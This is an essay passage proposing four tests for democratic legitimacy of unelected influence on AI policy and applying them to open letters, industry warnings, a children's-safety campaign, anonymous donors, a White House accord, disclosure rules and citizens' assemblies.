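Voters can't remove a persuader, but they can protect themselves if they know who is speaking and what that person wants, can respond, and can reverse the result. These conditions suggest four tests for influence without a mandate.

- **Disclosed interests.** Could the audience easily find out who is behind the message and what they stand to gain?
- **An aim that could be stated openly.** Would the message still work if the audience knew what it was for?
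- **A real chance to answer.** Can people who disagree reply before the decision, with access to the evidence they need?
- **Reversibility.** Can the public change course if the persuader was wrong?

The tests draw on a familiar idea in democratic theory. In *What Deliberative Democracy Means*, the political theorists Amy Gutmann and Dennis Thompson write that leaders should give reasons for their decisions and respond to the reasons citizens give. They allow bargaining and even secrecy, but only where these can be justified. The tests extend part of that duty to people who influence leaders. The four tests measure how fair a method is, so a false claim could pass them all.

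| Form of influence | Interests disclosed | Aim could be stated openly | Chance to answer | Reversible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public letter | Signatories yes, organizers and funders not always | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Company leader's warning about his own product | Partly | Probably | Partly, since outsiders lack his evidence | Yes, for any resulting law |
| Children's safety campaign meant to win rules on extinction risk | Depends on the campaign | Uncertain | Yes | Yes, by changing the law |
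| Anonymous donor's advertisement | No | Often doubtful | Weak | Not before the next election |
| Voluntary accord | Mostly | Yes | Very little | Yes for companies, hardly for the public |

A public letter does well on transparency because it states a demand and lists the people who signed it. Readers can give more weight to a retired professor than to someone with shares in an AI company. Letters would be more transparent if they also named their organizers and funders.

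When a company leader warns about his own product, everyone knows he has an interest, but not in which direction it biases him. He should say how the rule he wants would affect his company. He also knows things his critics don't. The outside evaluators that Dario Amodei offered to admit to Anthropic would make his claims easier for critics to answer, but only if the evaluators could publish their findings.

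### The children's campaign

The campaign on children's safety is the hardest case. Trippenbach and colleagues, who recommend this strategy, published their reasoning under their own names, so it would be unfair to accuse them of secrecy. But a parent who sees an advertisement about a chatbot and a suicide is unlikely to have read their paper.

Part of that reasoning should worry her. They write that people judge how common a danger is by how easily they can recall an example, and that news of one teenager's death may make such deaths seem more common than they are. They then recommend using this tendency to make AI more salient, with true stories of harm "regardless of how common they may be." A campaign that relies on people overestimating a danger is manipulative to that extent, even if every story in it is true. Campaigners can easily fix this by stating in their advertisements how often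 such cases are known to occur, or that nobody knows.

The second aim is not manipulative in itself. If the law protects children as promised, the parent gets what she supported, whatever else the campaigners hope it will lead to. But she would have reason to feel cheated if they had chosen it over a law that would protect children better, because it did more to prevent extinction.

Campaigners could test whether people still support their proposed rules after learning why the campaigners want them. They could show half of a sample the usual advertisement and the other half a version with an added sentence: "We also want these rules because we think more powerful AI could threaten humanity." If support stayed about the same, they could run the longer version and lose little. If support fell sharply, the campaign would depend on people not knowing about this motive.

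### Hidden donors and private agreements

An anonymous donor's advertisement is the hardest to defend as democratic, because viewers can't judge the donor's motives and opponents can't point out what he stands to gain. His aim may also be hard to guess, since most of the candidate advertising by AI groups in 2026 never mentioned AI.

Anonymity has respectable precedents. The *Federalist Papers* argued for the US Constitution under a pseudonym, and in 1958 the Supreme Court let the civil rights organization NAACP keep its membership lists from the state of Alabama, where members faced reprisals. An AI company's employee who gives $50 to a group that criticizes her employer might reasonably want the same protection. Anonymity is much harder to justify for someone who gives $5 million, because he has more power over others and is usually better able to withstand their anger.

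The White House Accord on Super Intelligence has the opposite weakness. Its parties and text are public, but other people had little chance to influence it. The accord required neither the public comment period that an agency rule usually goes through nor the vote in Congress that a law needs.

The public should also be able to correct mistakes in the accord, but the accord only lets companies withdraw. Citizens who think its promises are too weak can't amend them and can only ask Congress for a law.

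### What disclosure can do

Disclosure rules address the first test directly. A rule that traced large donations to their original source would stop donors from hiding behind nonprofits that fund super PACs.

Some evidence suggests that voters use such information. In a 2013 experiment by the political scientists Conor Dowling and Amber Wichowsky, people saw a group's advertisement attacking a candidate. Those who also learned about the group's donors supported the candidate more than those who didn't. But the researchers gave participants this information, whereas real voters would have to come across it in the news or look it up.

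Disclosure can also backfire. In 2005, the researchers Daylian Cain, George Loewenstein and Don Moore had people estimate the value of coins in a jar with help from advisers who had a better view. Some advisers earned more if the estimates were too high. When they had to disclose this, they exaggerated more, perhaps because they felt they had given fair warning. The estimators allowed for some of the bias but not enough. A company leader who admits his financial interest may similarly feel freer to exaggerate, and his audience may trust him more than it should.

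At best, disclosure helps people discount a message. It doesn't give anyone without money a message of their own.

### Citizens' assemblies

A citizens' assembly tries to fix that by having people chosen by lot hear from experts, discuss a question for several days or weekends, and make recommendations. Cremer and Kemp want proposals for reducing existential risk to go through such assemblies and then to a wider group of citizens, because ordinary people will bear the risk.

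They also argue that assemblies would make better decisions. They cite work by Lu Hong and Scott Page, who used mathematics and computer simulations to show that a diverse group of problem solvers can outperform a group of individually better ones. The result depends on everyone wanting the same thing and recognizing a better solution. People who disagree about AI often want different things, so diversity may help an assembly notice dangers without helping it agree on how much risk to accept.

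Citizens' assemblies have recommended major changes. According to Cremer and Kemp, those on climate have proposed new policies across many parts of the economy and laws against large-scale environmental destruction. Governments don't have to adopt these recommendations. The best-known success is in Ireland, where an assembly recommended legalizing abortion and about two-thirds of voters then chose to remove the constitutional ban in 2018. The assembly wasn't the only cause of that result, since politicians had agreed to hold the referendum and public opinion had been shifting for years.

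There is less evidence about assemblies on AI. In early 2024, Belgium convened 60 randomly chosen people to discuss AI. Negotiators had already agreed on the European AI Act, so the panel came too late to influence its main rules. An assembly on preemption would need to report before Congress votes.

The organizers of a citizens' assembly can steer it. *Citizens' assemblies are open to manipulation* (2016) quotes the researcher O'Malley, who had helped run a citizens' jury and found the choice of experts "highly significant." The article also warns that group discussion can silence minorities and push opinion to extremes, and it recommends giving members opposing briefs. In an assembly on AI, people who fear loss of control, those who focus on present harms and those who regard AI as a normal technology could each choose witnesses. Members should also be able to add options, so that the organizers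 don't control the agenda.

Random selection has limits as well. In a random group of 100, the share holding a given view will often differ from the public's by several percentage points, and sometimes by as many as ten. People who accept an invitation to spend their weekends discussing AI may also care more about it than those who decline.

Members of an assembly, like the signatories of an open letter, are not elected, and voters can't remove them. Letting an assembly make law would therefore be a mistake. A legislature could instead commit in advance to debating the assembly's recommendations and publishing its reasons for rejecting any of them, which would leave the decision with people voters can replace.
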